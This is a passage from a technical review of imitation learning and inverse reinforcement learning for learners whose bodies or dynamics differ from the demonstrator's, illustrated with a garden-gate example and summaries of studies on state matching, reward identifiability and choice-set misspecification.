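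This works because both walkers spend much of their time at G. Suppose instead that the run ends on arrival and the learner matches transitions. The demonstrator made three transitions, from S to the gate, from the gate to the bed and from the bed to G, and the learner can't make any of them. Every policy open to the learner is then at distance 1, so matching doesn't favor policies that reach G over any others.

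Żołna, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space*, encountered this problem in two grid worlds, where an agent had to find a goal without stepping on a trap. Of the four kinds of agent, one moved one square horizontally or vertically, one moved like a chess king, one moved like a knight, and one made two-square jumps that included all the knight's moves. Each kind demonstrated for every kind of learner, giving 16 pairs per world.

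In eight of the pairs, the demonstrator and learner had no moves in common. Learners that matched consecutive states succeeded in at most 5 percent of attempts in each of these pairs. A single step was enough to distinguish the learner from the demonstrator, since a knight never lands on a neighbouring square and a king always does. The discriminator could therefore reject the learner's runs regardless of where they were heading.

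Żołna and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing states further apart in time. One version paired each state with a randomly chosen earlier one. Another scored a state against all the others in the run and limited the influence of the pairs that most clearly distinguished the learner from the demonstrator. Both worked well when the learner and demonstrator shared no moves. Matching single states also worked well, but it needed far more demonstrations to match their performance in the world where the agent could see the whole map. These results are fairly encouraging for state matching, because the failure came from requiring the same steps. However, all these learners also received a reward for reaching the goal, and every method did worse without it.

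Sometimes the learner can't even be in the demonstrated states. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) considers simulated robots whose limb lengths and joint ranges differ from the demonstrator's. An earlier method starts the learner's practice runs from recorded states, but here the learner's body can't take up those positions. The paper's method starts them from states that a good policy for the learner's own body would visit. A more radical option is to leave the body out of the state. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (Baram and Mannor, 2019) does this by imitating the demonstrator's effect on the environment. The stacking robot would then match the positions of the blocks and ignore the person's hand.

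### Meeting the learner halfway

The methods so far change what the learner matches. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano also proposes changing what the demonstrator shows. The article compares his ideas with a 2004 algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which alternates between looking for a score that separates the demonstrator from every policy found so far and training a new policy to do well on that score. Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner can optimise any such score as well as the demonstrator can.

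Christiano gives the example of a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star but the learner can't learn to. A classifier trained to tell the two apart may learn the rule that whoever collects a star is human. A learner trained to satisfy this rule will chase stars it can't get and may end up with very few points, even if it could have scored as highly as the human in other ways.

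Christiano suggests that the human look at what the classifier has learned and then play for a high score without doing anything that identifies them as human. In this example, they would stop collecting stars. The classifier then trains on the new recordings, and the process repeats until the learner can remove every difference the classifier finds. He admits that this may be hard when people and machines move through the game in very different ways. In that case, the person could steer the learner's own character with instructions such as "move to point X". He adds that researchers already do something similar informally, by choosing tasks that their systems can accomplish and methods that their systems can imitate.

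This proposal fits well with defining intent as what the demonstrator wants this particular learner to do. A demonstrator who has the key but knows the learner doesn't would walk around the hedge, so the recording would show the route they want the learner to take, and copying it would be right. But the demonstrator has to know the learner's limits and be willing to record again, so the proposal doesn't help with existing videos.

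Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, found that people can learn to adapt their demonstrations to a robot. They started with simulated demonstrations that all completed the task. Varying the path, the angle of contact or the timing reduced the trained robot's success rate by 70 percentage points on average. They then asked 20 novices to practise demonstrating. Half practised with an augmented-reality display that showed a corridor to move through, a suitable grasp and a speed limit, and the other half practised just as much without it.

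Afterwards, everyone recorded new demonstrations without the display, and Sun and colleagues trained a separate robot policy on each person's recordings. Policies from the group that had used the display succeeded more often, by 63 points on average at picking up blocks and by 55 points on a longer task. Two months later, with no further practice, that group still led by 24 points on a task with an obstacle and by 39 points on handling fruit.

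These effects are large, but the study tests only part of Christiano's proposal. The robots learned to predict actions, not to match states. The participants mainly learned to move in a consistent way that suited the robot, and they didn't have to give up anything the robot couldn't do. The study shows that demonstrators can adapt to a learner, but not how well state matching would work if they did.

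### When an exact match exists

It would help to know in advance whether a learner can match a demonstrator at all. Viano and colleagues turn their system of linear equations, mentioned earlier, into a test. Let ρ be the demonstrator's state occupancy and P_L the learner's dynamics. An exact match requires action probabilities π(a | s) that add up to 1 in each state and satisfy, for every state s′,

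ρ(s′) = (1 − γ) · p₀(s′) + γ · Σ_s ρ(s) · Σ_a π(a | s) · P_L(s′ | s, a)

Viano and colleagues state that a match exists exactly when adding the right-hand sides to the coefficient matrix as an extra column doesn't change its rank, which is the standard test for whether linear equations have a solution.

The rank test can pass even when no match exists, because it doesn't require the probabilities to be non-negative. Suppose the demonstrator always steps left, while the learner has two actions that take it left 60 and 40 percent of the time. Choosing the first action with probability 3 and the second with probability −2 solves the equations, so the learner passes the test, but no actual policy takes it left more than 60 percent of the time. Failing the test does rule out a match, but after a pass an engineer still has to check for a solution without negative values, which a linear program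 can do.

When an exact match does exist, Viano and colleagues limit what it can cost. They compare two learners with the same body. One matches a demonstrator who shares its dynamics, and the other matches a demonstrator with different dynamics P_E. Under the true reward, the returns of the two learners differ by at most

γ · Rmax / (1 − γ)² · max over s, a of Σ_s′ |P_L(s′ | s, a) − P_E(s′ | s, a)|

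A learner that matches its demonstrator's states exactly earns the same reward, so this difference is the value of what only one of the two bodies can do.

A single gate makes the bound useless. In the original garden, the gate was locked to the demonstrator but is open to the learner, so a step right from S leaves the demonstrator at S and takes the learner into the gateway, each with probability 1. The sum for that step is |0 − 1| + |1 − 0| = 2, its largest possible value. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 180 · Rmax, but no two returns can differ by more than 20 · Rmax. If the only reward is 1 for arriving at G, the actual loss is 0.73 − 0.39 = 0.34.

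The bound uses the largest difference anywhere, whether or not a good route depends on it, so a gate that opened onto a dead end would give the same 180 · Rmax. The bound is more informative when the differences are small and occur everywhere. If each of the learner's actions goes astray 1 percentage point less often than the demonstrator's, the sum is 0.02 and the bound is 1.8 · Rmax.

### Copying the demonstrator's accidents

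Viano and colleagues also give an example of a more able learner making mistakes on purpose. A demonstrator heads for a good state, which earns 1 per step, but sometimes slips into a bad state, which earns −1 per step. Neither state has an exit. The learner never slips, so it could always reach the good state. But if the demonstrator slipped in 10 percent of runs, a learner that matches their occupancy has to choose the bad state in 10 percent of its own. With γ at 0.9, it earns 7.2 on average instead of 9.

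The proposed method trains the learner against an imaginary opponent that takes over a fixed share of its actions and makes the worst possible moves. If the opponent acts 10 percent of the time, it produces all the slips needed to match the recordings, and the learner can aim for the good state whenever it has control. After training, the opponent is removed and the learner earns the full 9. In grid worlds with random disturbances, this method did better than ordinary matching when the demonstrator's movements were much noisier than the learner's, but sometimes did slightly worse when the noise was similar.

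The method suits a clumsy demonstrator better than one locked out by a gate. In theory, the opponent's share of control should be half the largest difference between the demonstrator's and learner's dynamics. For the newly opened gate, that difference is 2, so the opponent would control every action.

### Leaving the route with a reward from outside

A learner that can use the gate needs a reason to depart from the demonstration, and in many experiments the engineer adds a separate reward for completing the task. Each of Żołna and colleagues' grid worlds had 16 pairs of demonstrator and learner, and in two of those pairs the learner could make all the demonstrator's moves and some others. A king, for instance, learned from an agent that couldn't move diagonally. These learners could imitate perfectly and usually reached the goal, but a discriminator would penalise any diagonal step as a sign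 that the run wasn't the demonstrator's.

To solve this, Żołna and colleagues faded out the imitation. The learner's reward at each step was

task reward + τ · imitation reward

where the task reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing, and τ was either 0 or 1 for a whole run. The chance that τ was 1 equalled the learner's current failure rate. A learner that succeeded 80 percent of the time would therefore imitate in only a fifth of its runs. It also knew the value of τ, so it could learn one way of moving for runs with imitation and another for runs without.

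With this change, the more able learners reached the goal in about 15 percent fewer steps. In a three-dimensional maze from the video game *Doom*, the demonstrator could press only one button at a time. Fading out imitation cut the number of steps by about 10 percent for a learner with the same restriction and by about 20 percent for one that could press several buttons together. The reduction was up to 50 percent for a learner that could press buttons together but couldn't turn left, so its abilities only partly overlapped with the demonstrator's.

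This is clear evidence that imitation can hold a capable learner back, but it doesn't show that a learner can work out from a demonstration when to depart from it. The gain required the task reward, and the fading method can't be used without that reward. The demonstrations still mattered, because no agent in the grid worlds learned to reach the goal from the task reward alone. They led the learner to the goal, and the task reward then made any quicker route acceptable. In the garden, a reward for reaching G would send the learner over the flower bed unless the engineer had thought to include the flowers in the reward.

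The earlier *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (Price and Boutilier, 2003) relies on outside rewards even more openly. Its learner knows its own reward function, which may differ from the demonstrator's, and uses the demonstrator only to learn where valuable states are and how to reach them. If the demonstrator moved from a state towards something valuable, the learner raises its estimate of that state's value, because it assumes it could make the same move.

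A learner that wrongly assumes it can make the demonstrator's moves can get stuck, repeatedly returning to a state that looks valuable because of a move it can't make. In one test, the demonstrator could move in the four compass directions, while the learner had diagonal moves in place of east and west. The learner got stuck so often that it did worse in the long run than one with no demonstrator. Price and Boutilier then had the learner test whether any of its own actions had the same effect as the demonstrator's move, and ignore that move if none did. With this change, it learned faster than the learner with no demonstrator.

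Ignoring a move the learner can't copy can also make it give up too early. In another test, the demonstrator used a move unavailable to the learner to cross a river where every step carried a penalty. A learner that discarded the move stayed away from the river and never found the goal beyond it. Price and Boutilier then had the learner search nearby for a "bridge", a short series of its own moves that rejoins the demonstrator's path further on. With this search, it found a way across and quickly settled on the best route.

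*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses bridges with neural networks. In a maze where the demonstrator and learner shared only some moves, the learner found the best route after 43,000 practice steps, compared with 121,000 for the same algorithm without demonstrations. In a second maze, the learner had to push a rolling ball diagonally instead of along the axes, so it shared no pushes with the demonstrator. Bridges still improved the final score from 0.83 to 0.95.

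The method also adjusts how much the learner relies on the demonstrator. In *Space Invaders*, the demonstrator's influence rose early in training and fell almost to zero by the end, as the learner became the better player. On three games where the learner and demonstrator had the same actions, the learner easily beat its mediocre demonstrators, while Torabi and colleagues' transition-matching method only approached the demonstrators' level. Again, unlike the transition-matching method, the learner received the game's score as its reward.

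An outside reward can also encourage departures that nobody wants. The robot hands in *ExoStart* (2025) used reinforcement learning that started from human demonstrations, and some exploited shortcuts in the task or moved their joints unrealistically fast. The researchers added rules that ended a run when this happened. Even so, one hand learned to unscrew a nut with two fingers, although the operator had used three. That departure seems harmless, but the paper describes a general trade-off in which forcing a match can make learning worse and allowing departures usually leads to undesired behaviour.

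### Inferring that only the goal matters

*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct recent test of a learner more capable than its demonstrator, and the test uses no outside reward. People control a robot arm with a joystick that moves only some of its joints at a time, so the recorded movements are slow and broken up, although the arm could move smoothly. Li and colleagues say that transition matching would reproduce these movements because it aims at the demonstrator's transitions. They instead use the recorded states to infer a reward that measures only progress towards the goal.

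In the garden, the method would give each cell on the detour the value 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of steps the demonstrator still had to take, so S gets 0.9⁹, or 0.39, and G gets 1. The gateway and the flower bed have no values until the learner tries the shortcut. Since the shortcut starts and ends in cells with known values, the method then fills in the two between them by spacing the exponents evenly. The gateway gets 0.9⁶, or 0.53, and the bed gets 0.9³, or 0.73. The reward for each step is the increase in value. With later rewards discounted at 0.9, the shortcut returns 0.54 and the detour 0.39, so the learner takes the shortcut.

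On a real robot arm doing a pick-and-place task, the method cut the time from 100 seconds with ordinary imitation to 12. Ordinary imitation here meant copying actions, so the result doesn't show how long a state-matching learner would have taken. It does show that a learner with only recordings can outperform a demonstrator who was limited by their equipment.

But the method relies on Li and colleagues' assumption that the demonstrator was heading for a goal and did as well as the restricted controls allowed. That is reasonable for someone using an awkward joystick. In the garden, it amounts to assuming that the gate was locked, and the method gives the flower bed a high value because it lies on a quick route to G.

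## Whether demonstrations fix a reward that transfers

A learner that leaves the demonstrated route relies on its inferred reward to rank routes under dynamics the demonstrator never faced. That ranking can be wrong even when the reward fits every recording, because many rewards fit the same behaviour and can favour different actions for a learner with a different body.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

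Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which route is best, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this holds for rescaling in general. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the best route either, as long as all runs are the same length.

Places the demonstrator couldn't reach are a bigger problem. If the garden gate was locked, an engineer can assign the gateway and the flower bed any reward, from a large bonus to a large penalty, and explain the detour equally well.

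Potential shaping, which AIRL tries to remove, can mislead the learner even about places the demonstrator did visit. For rewards over states and actions, the shaping formula given earlier becomes

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where E averages over the next states that action a leads to under the demonstrator's dynamics.

Suppose a boat comes to a fork where the left branch leads to a harbour and the right branch to the open sea. The reward is 1 in the harbour and 0 elsewhere, γ is 0.9, and the run ends after either branch. The demonstrator steers with a wheel, so steering left takes the boat left. Let Φ be 1 in the harbour and 0 elsewhere. The shaped reward is then 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 for steering left at the fork and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 in the harbour. The learner has a tiller, which turns the boat right when pushed left.

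| Action at the fork | Where the boat goes | Return on r | Return on r′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel to the left | Harbour | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wheel to the right | Sea | 0 | 0 |
| Tiller to the left | Sea | 0 | 0.9 |
| Tiller to the right | Harbour | 0.9 | 0 |

With the wheel, the two rewards give identical returns, so we can't distinguish them from any recording of the demonstrator. With the tiller, a learner that maximizes r′ steers the boat out to sea, because the shaping has moved the reward for reaching the harbour onto the hand movement that led there with the wheel.

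Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit a demonstrator who follows the noisy model used in maximum causal entropy inference. That model's equations rearrange to

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)]

Unlimited recordings would reveal the policy π, but not V. Any list of numbers for V, one per state, gives a reward that explains the demonstrator's behavior perfectly, and any two such rewards differ by a shaping term. The garden has twelve cells, so twelve numbers remain free, one of which accounts for the harmless constant.

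### Assuming that only states matter

AIRL's assumption that the reward doesn't depend on the action can remove most of this freedom. The formula above must then give the same r for every action in a state, so for any two actions a and b

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = γ · Σ_s′ [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, b)] · V(s′)

The left side comes from the recordings, and the right side compares V at the places the two actions lead to. Cao and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for such comparisons to determine the reward. These generalise the condition Fu and colleagues proved for AIRL. In the boat example, the assumption rules out r′ because r′ gives different rewards for steering left and right at the same fork.

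The assumption can be wrong, though. If the demonstrator avoided a movement because it was tiring, a state-only reward has to penalize the state the movement led to instead. The assumption also doesn't help with the flower bed, because a locked-out demonstrator has no action that leads there.

### Watching the same goal under different dynamics

A second demonstrator can also rule out r′, without that assumption. Someone with the same goal who steers with a tiller will usually push right, whereas r′ predicts that they will push left. In general, a wrong reward is consistent with both demonstrations only if it differs from the true one by a term that counts as shaping under both dynamics.

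Cao and colleagues proved that sufficiently different environments identify the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turned this into a condition that is easy to check and also necessary:

rank [E − γP₁, E − γP₂] = 2|S| − 1

Here |S| is the number of states. P₁ and P₂ are the transition matrices of the two environments, with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each next state. The matrix E copies each state's number to all of its actions. The columns of E − γP₁ generate every shaping term in the first environment, and those of E − γP₂ do the same for the second. Both sets of shaping terms include the constants, so the rank can't exceed 2|S| − 1. If it reaches that value, the two sets share only constants.

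The 2022 paper also gives conditions under which the learner doesn't need to identify the reward fully. An ambiguity left by the demonstrations can't change the learner's best policy if it also counts as shaping under the learner's dynamics.

Two demonstrators in the same environment can also be enough to identify the reward if they discount the future differently, as Cao and colleagues showed, but the engineer has to know both discount factors. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) give the example of doctors who take patients off ventilators more or less aggressively, depending on how much weight they give to immediate changes in the patient's condition. They prove that if the engineer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward fits or exactly one does, up to a constant, and that one may be false. The second outcome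 is more dangerous because a unique answer looks like success. In their experiments with more than two demonstrators, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so additional demonstrators can reveal that the assumed factors are wrong.

### A reward that nearly fits and points the wrong way

These theorems assume that the engineer knows the demonstrators' exact action probabilities. From a finite set of recordings, the engineer can at best recover a reward under which the demonstrators are nearly optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that this can guarantee little.

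The example has two states, two actions and a discount factor γ of 0.9. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. One demonstrator lands in state 0 with probability 0.75, whichever action they take. The other lands there with probability 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises this to 0.25 + β, where β is small. Any β above 0 satisfies the rank condition.

The negative of the true reward explains the first demonstrator perfectly, since someone whose actions have no effect will act at random whatever they want. It explains the second almost as well. With β at 0.01, the second demonstrator picks the action that favours state 0 about 49.8 percent of the time under the true reward and about 50.2 percent under its negative. Telling these rates apart with 95 percent confidence would take more than 100,000 recorded choices in that state. Requiring the reward to depend only on the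 state doesn't rule out the negative, because both rewards already meet that requirement.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that a learner with the negated reward loses about 4.81 in discounted reward plus entropy in a new environment where actions have large effects. That number matches an environment where state 1 has no exit and the learner in state 0 chooses between staying and moving to state 1. The best possible total there is about 16.2. A learner with the negated reward that starts in state 0 stays there with a probability of about 96 percent at each step, although the reward is in state 1. The formula printed in the paper describes a different environment, in which the loss would be about 1.1.

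### How different the environments have to be

The rank condition either holds or fails, so it doesn't measure how close the example comes to failing it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one family of shaping terms and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The first angle is always 0 because both families contain the constants. The second, θ₂, is 0 exactly when the rank condition fails, and in the two-state example it shrinks in proportion to β.

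Suppose both demonstrators are within ε of optimal for the inferred reward. Then under any dynamics whatsoever, the learner's loss is at most

ε / [η · σ · sin²(θ₂/2)]

where η and σ depend on the size of the problem and the demonstrators' randomness. Each demonstrator narrows the true reward down to a strip around a line. If two strips cross at a right angle, their overlap is small, but if they are almost parallel, it is very long. The factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is 2 at a right angle and about 3,300 at two degrees.

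An experiment tested this on a windy grid, with one demonstrator in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Stronger wind made θ₂ larger, and the inferred reward transferred better, both to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid where each action had the effect that a different action had before.

The bound is weak as a practical guarantee. For the usual entropy model, η and σ contribute a factor that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ at 0.9, part of that factor alone is 2¹² · e²⁰, or about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constant tends to be large and leave open whether it can be improved. The bound also gets weaker as the demonstrator becomes less random, because someone who almost never makes a mistake reveals little about how bad the alternatives are.

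With a single demonstrator, they can guarantee transfer only for small changes. The loss is then at most

(2/η) · max{2ε/σ, D² · sin² θ_max}

where D is the largest distance between two candidate rewards and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics. Better data reduces only the part with ε. The other part depends on how much the dynamics have changed, and the sine of θ_max is at most

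γ/(1 − γ) · √(|S|/|A|) · ‖P_new − P_old‖

where |A| is the number of actions and the last factor is the spectral norm of the change.

In the garden, which has twelve cells and four possible moves, this limit is about 22q, where q is the fraction of attempts in which the gate opens for the learner. A sine never exceeds 1, so the limit is informative only if the gate opens less than once in 22 attempts. The theorem also assumes that every state gets some visits, which a locked gate prevents. It suits small changes, such as a slightly heavier robot, better than new abilities.

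### What more demonstrations can't fix

Villin and colleagues, whose algorithm chooses the dynamics in which the demonstrator performs, separate the two sources of error in a more general theorem. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner's loss under any dynamics P is at most

A / (number of demonstrations) + C · g(P) · B²

A grows with the number of independent aspects of the reward that the training environments can reveal. B limits the size of the reward's weights, C is a factor that doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, and g(P) measures how much the best behaviour under P depends on aspects that no training environment reveals. More demonstrations shrink the first term but don't change the second. If the gate was locked in every training environment, only a new environment where the demonstrator could reach the bed would help.

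Villin and colleagues' main experiment used random environments with 20 states and five actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations, either from a training set of ten environments or from just one of them, and then evaluated it on 1,000 unseen environments. In training, taking a given action in a given state always led to the same next state, whereas in the test the outcomes were random. In the "uniformly diverse" training sets, every pair of environments differed by about the same amount in what they revealed about the reward. In the "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some environments stood out much more than others. The table gives the worst loss over the unseen environments, multiplied by 100.

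| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inference, environments chosen actively | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| The same, after first cycling through the list | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward inference, environments taken in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Robust imitation (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward inference from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
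| GAIL from one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

Reward inference from a single environment did worse than plain cloning on both kinds of training set, which counts against favouring it simply because rewards are supposed to transfer. Villin and colleagues attribute its poor results to the term that more data can't reduce. On the uniformly diverse sets, variety accounted for most of the improvement, cutting the loss from 18.18 to 3.15. Choosing the environments carefully added little there, but it mattered much more on the arbitrarily diverse sets.

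RIME also gets a notable result, 4.91, by training one policy to imitate demonstrators in several environments and using that policy everywhere, with no further planning. Some of the apparent advantage of inferring rewards may therefore come from seeing varied demonstrations.

The experiment can't settle the dispute with state matching because Villin and colleagues didn't test a method, such as SAIL, that adapts its actions to the new dynamics. The task would also have put such a method at a disadvantage. Every state-action pair had its own random reward, so a copied action earned that reward wherever it led, which helps cloning. In the garden or the boat, an action matters because of where it leads. GAIL's score also needs careful interpretation. Under the paper's protocol, only cloning and RIME reuse a fixed policy, so the score seems to come from training new policies on GAIL's learned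 reward, which earlier experiments had found unreliable.

A second experiment used mazes of 49 cells with three goals of different value. The learner could choose among 100 mazes, about a third of which had no route to any goal. When it actively selected mazes, it reached the same loss after 20 demonstrations as it did after 100 when it took the mazes in turn. It often picked unsolvable mazes, where the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that all the reachable cells were equally good. Closing off G in the garden could help in the same way. If the demonstrator still walked along the hedge, the walk itself must have mattered to them.

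### Choosing among the rewards that still fit

Often the engineer has only the recordings and can't ask for more. Ordinary reward inference then picks one of the rewards that fit them, more or less arbitrarily, and relies on it being close to the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead plan for the worst case among all the rewards that fit. Their algorithm covers problems where the aim is to judge which of two policies is better.

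One way to apply the idea is to compare each policy with the best policy for each possible reward, then choose the one whose greatest loss is smallest. This rule can favour entering the bed even when doing so might earn a negative reward. Suppose the gate was locked, arriving at G earns 1, and entering the bed earns an unknown amount between −1 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the detour could lose up to 1.15 if the bed earns 1, and the shortcut could lose up to 0.47 if it earns −1. Of the two routes, the rule therefore favours the shortcut over the flowers. If the engineer rules out positive values for the bed, the detour's greatest loss falls to 0.34 and the rule favours the detour. Syed and Schapire's rule instead compares the learner with the demonstrator, so a missed benefit doesn't count against the detour.

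Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider worst-case methods potentially too conservative and generally hard to compute, so they average over the rewards that fit the demonstrations. They show that the usual weighting, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, favours some demonstrator policies over others even before any data is collected. They construct a weighting that removes this bias in the demonstrator's environment, though not necessarily in the learner's.

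For a demonstrator who always acts optimally, the average reward then takes a simple form, apart from its scale:

- 1 for the demonstrated action in a state the demonstrator visited;
- 0 for any other action in such a state;
- 1 divided by the number of actions, for every action in an unvisited state.

If walkers in the garden have a fifth action, standing still, and the demonstrator uses it at G, the detour earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. The shortcut earns 0 for leaving S in the wrong direction, 0.2 each in the gateway and on the bed, and 1 per step at G, for a discounted total of 7.63. The learner therefore takes the detour, whatever the demonstrator's reason for taking it.

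A learner that plans on the average of the rewards the demonstrator might have had tends to copy the demonstrator's actions. Lazzati and Metelli saw this in a grid world where the learner's arrow keys worked in reverse. Planning on the average reward produced nearly the same behaviour as matching state-action pairs, with the learner trying to press the keys the demonstrator had pressed. This is a poor result for a learner with a different body. It presumably happens because the average includes many rewards that value a movement for its own sake, so an engineer who is sure that only states matter should leave those rewards out.

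### Transfer to one known environment

An engineer usually has one particular robot in mind, so the reward doesn't need to work everywhere. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They use demonstrations from a source environment and data from the target environment that need not come from an expert.

An engineer can remove the shaping ambiguity by assuming the average immediate reward in each state under some reference policy, for example the immediate reward of giving no treatment to a patient in each condition. This supplies one number per state, exactly as many as shaping leaves free. If the numbers are wrong, the inferred reward will still explain the source demonstrations but may mislead the learner in the target environment.

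Hao and colleagues then ask how best to use limited data. They solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels the leading effect of error from fitting the source data but leaves errors in the estimated dynamics. The obvious procedure, estimating the reward first and then planning with it, carries the fitting error directly into the plan.

Both procedures were tested on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight combinations of treatments. With 2,500 episodes of demonstrations, solving the equations together cut the mean squared error in the estimated values of states from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss of the resulting treatment policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. Both procedures must have ranked most treatments correctly, despite the large errors in value.

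The target dynamics in this test changed how likely outcomes were but made no new ones possible. The theory also requires the source data to cover the states and actions that the best target policy uses. A newly opened gate violates that requirement, so better statistics can't make up for the missing evidence about the bed.

### Checking a particular case

An engineer can test whether the ambiguity matters by looking for two rewards that fit the recordings about equally well but lead the learner to take different routes. If no such pair exists among the rewards the demonstrator could plausibly have had, the learner can safely plan with any of those that fit, even without knowing the true one. In small problems with known dynamics, the engineer can calculate whether such a pair exists. With large neural networks, the engineer can train several rewards from different initial weights and compare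 the resulting routes, which will catch some disagreements but not all.

If the search finds such a pair, the situation where the two rewards disagree shows which demonstration is missing. Because the gate was locked during the demonstrations, a reward that ignores the flower bed and one that heavily penalises crossing it fit equally well but lead the learner to take different routes. One walk with the gate open could largely decide between them. If nobody can repeat the walk, recordings of the same person near other flower beds might be enough, if the engineer is willing to assume that the person values all flower beds alike.

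Which rewards fit a demonstration also depends on what the demonstrator was able to do. If the demonstrator walked past a gate, for example, the engineer has to know whether it was open.

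## Why the demonstrator did not take the shortcut

Unless the demonstrator knew about the shortcut and could have taken it, their detour doesn't show that they disliked it. The behaviours a demonstrator could have shown are their choice set. A learner that assumes the wrong choice set can misjudge what the demonstrator wanted, even if the recording is perfectly accurate.

The demonstrator may have had an option without noticing it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, and never sees the cheaper, larger pack. A learner that assumes the shopper compared the two packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

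### Was the gate open?

Suppose each step in the garden costs 1. Before watching the demonstrator, the learner thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they would count a trampled bed as a loss of 20, and a 90 percent chance that they wouldn't mind at all. It applies the noisy model of choice described earlier, also called the Boltzmann model, to whole routes:

P(route) = exp(β · return of the route) / sum of exp(β · return) over the choice set

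A higher β means that the person picks the better route more reliably. Here β is 1.

If the gate was open, the choice set contains both routes. For someone who doesn't mind about the bed, the detour returns −9 and the shortcut −3, so they take the detour with probability 1/(1 + e⁶), or about 0.0025. For someone who does mind, the shortcut returns −23, so they almost always take the detour. After seeing the detour, the learner's belief that the demonstrator minds is

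0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0025) ≈ 0.98

The shortcut now has an expected return of about −22.6, compared with −9 for the detour, so the learner walks around.

If the gate was locked for the demonstrator, the detour is no evidence about the flowers, so the learner's belief stays at 0.1. The shortcut's expected return is −3 − 0.1 × 20 = −5, and the learner goes through the gate.

In general, if p is the probability that the demonstrator minds and D is the damage if they do, the learner should take the shortcut when

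p · D < 6

because the shortcut saves six steps. With D at 20, the learner should switch to the detour once p exceeds 0.3, whereas the worst-case rules described earlier ignore p.

A learner that assumes a locked gate was open repeats the demonstrator's detour and does 4 worse on average than it could have. If it instead assumes that an open gate was locked, it tramples a bed that the demonstrator almost certainly cared about and does about 13.6 worse on average. The second mistake is worse with these numbers, but if the damage were 7 instead of 20, that mistake would leave the learner less than 1 worse off on average.

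### When the learner doesn't know

A learner that is unsure of the gate's state can infer it together with the demonstrator's preference. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes how to do this for an agent that knows its surroundings better than the observer does. The observer lists every combination of goal and starting situation, then multiplies each combination's weight by the probability of each observed action under that combination.

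Suppose the learner initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the gate was open. Most people with an open gate would have used it, but everyone with a locked gate would have walked around, so watching the detour lowers the learner's belief that the gate was open to 9 percent. Its belief that the demonstrator minds about the bed rises only to 18 percent. This is below the 30 percent needed for the learner to walk around, so it takes the shortcut. It would walk around only if it had been at least 74 percent sure, before watching, that the gate was open.

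This calculation assumes that the lock is unrelated to the flowers. In a real garden, somebody may have locked the gate to protect the bed. The lock would then be evidence about what people there want, even though the demonstrator's detour is not.

### What a question is worth

The learner could also ask. If it knows the gate was locked, p is 0.1 and the shortcut's expected return is −5. If it first asks whether the demonstrator minds about the bed, it will take the shortcut nine times out of ten and the detour once, for an average of

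0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−9) = −3.6

An honest answer is therefore worth 1.4 steps, and the learner should ask if doing so costs less than that.

For other beliefs, the question is worth 14p steps when p is below 0.3 and 6(1 − p) steps when it is above. The value peaks at 4.2 steps when p is 0.3 and the learner is undecided between the two routes. If the gate was open and p is 0.98, the question is worth about 0.13 of a step, because the learner can already infer the answer from the detour.

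A learner that began by believing there was a 50 percent chance the gate was open can ask two useful questions. Asking about the bed is worth about 2.5 steps, and asking whether the gate was open is worth about 1.3. The learner ultimately needs to know the demonstrator's view of the bed, but an engineer may be able to find out about the gate without the demonstrator, for instance by checking who had a key.

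### What happens when the choice set is wrong

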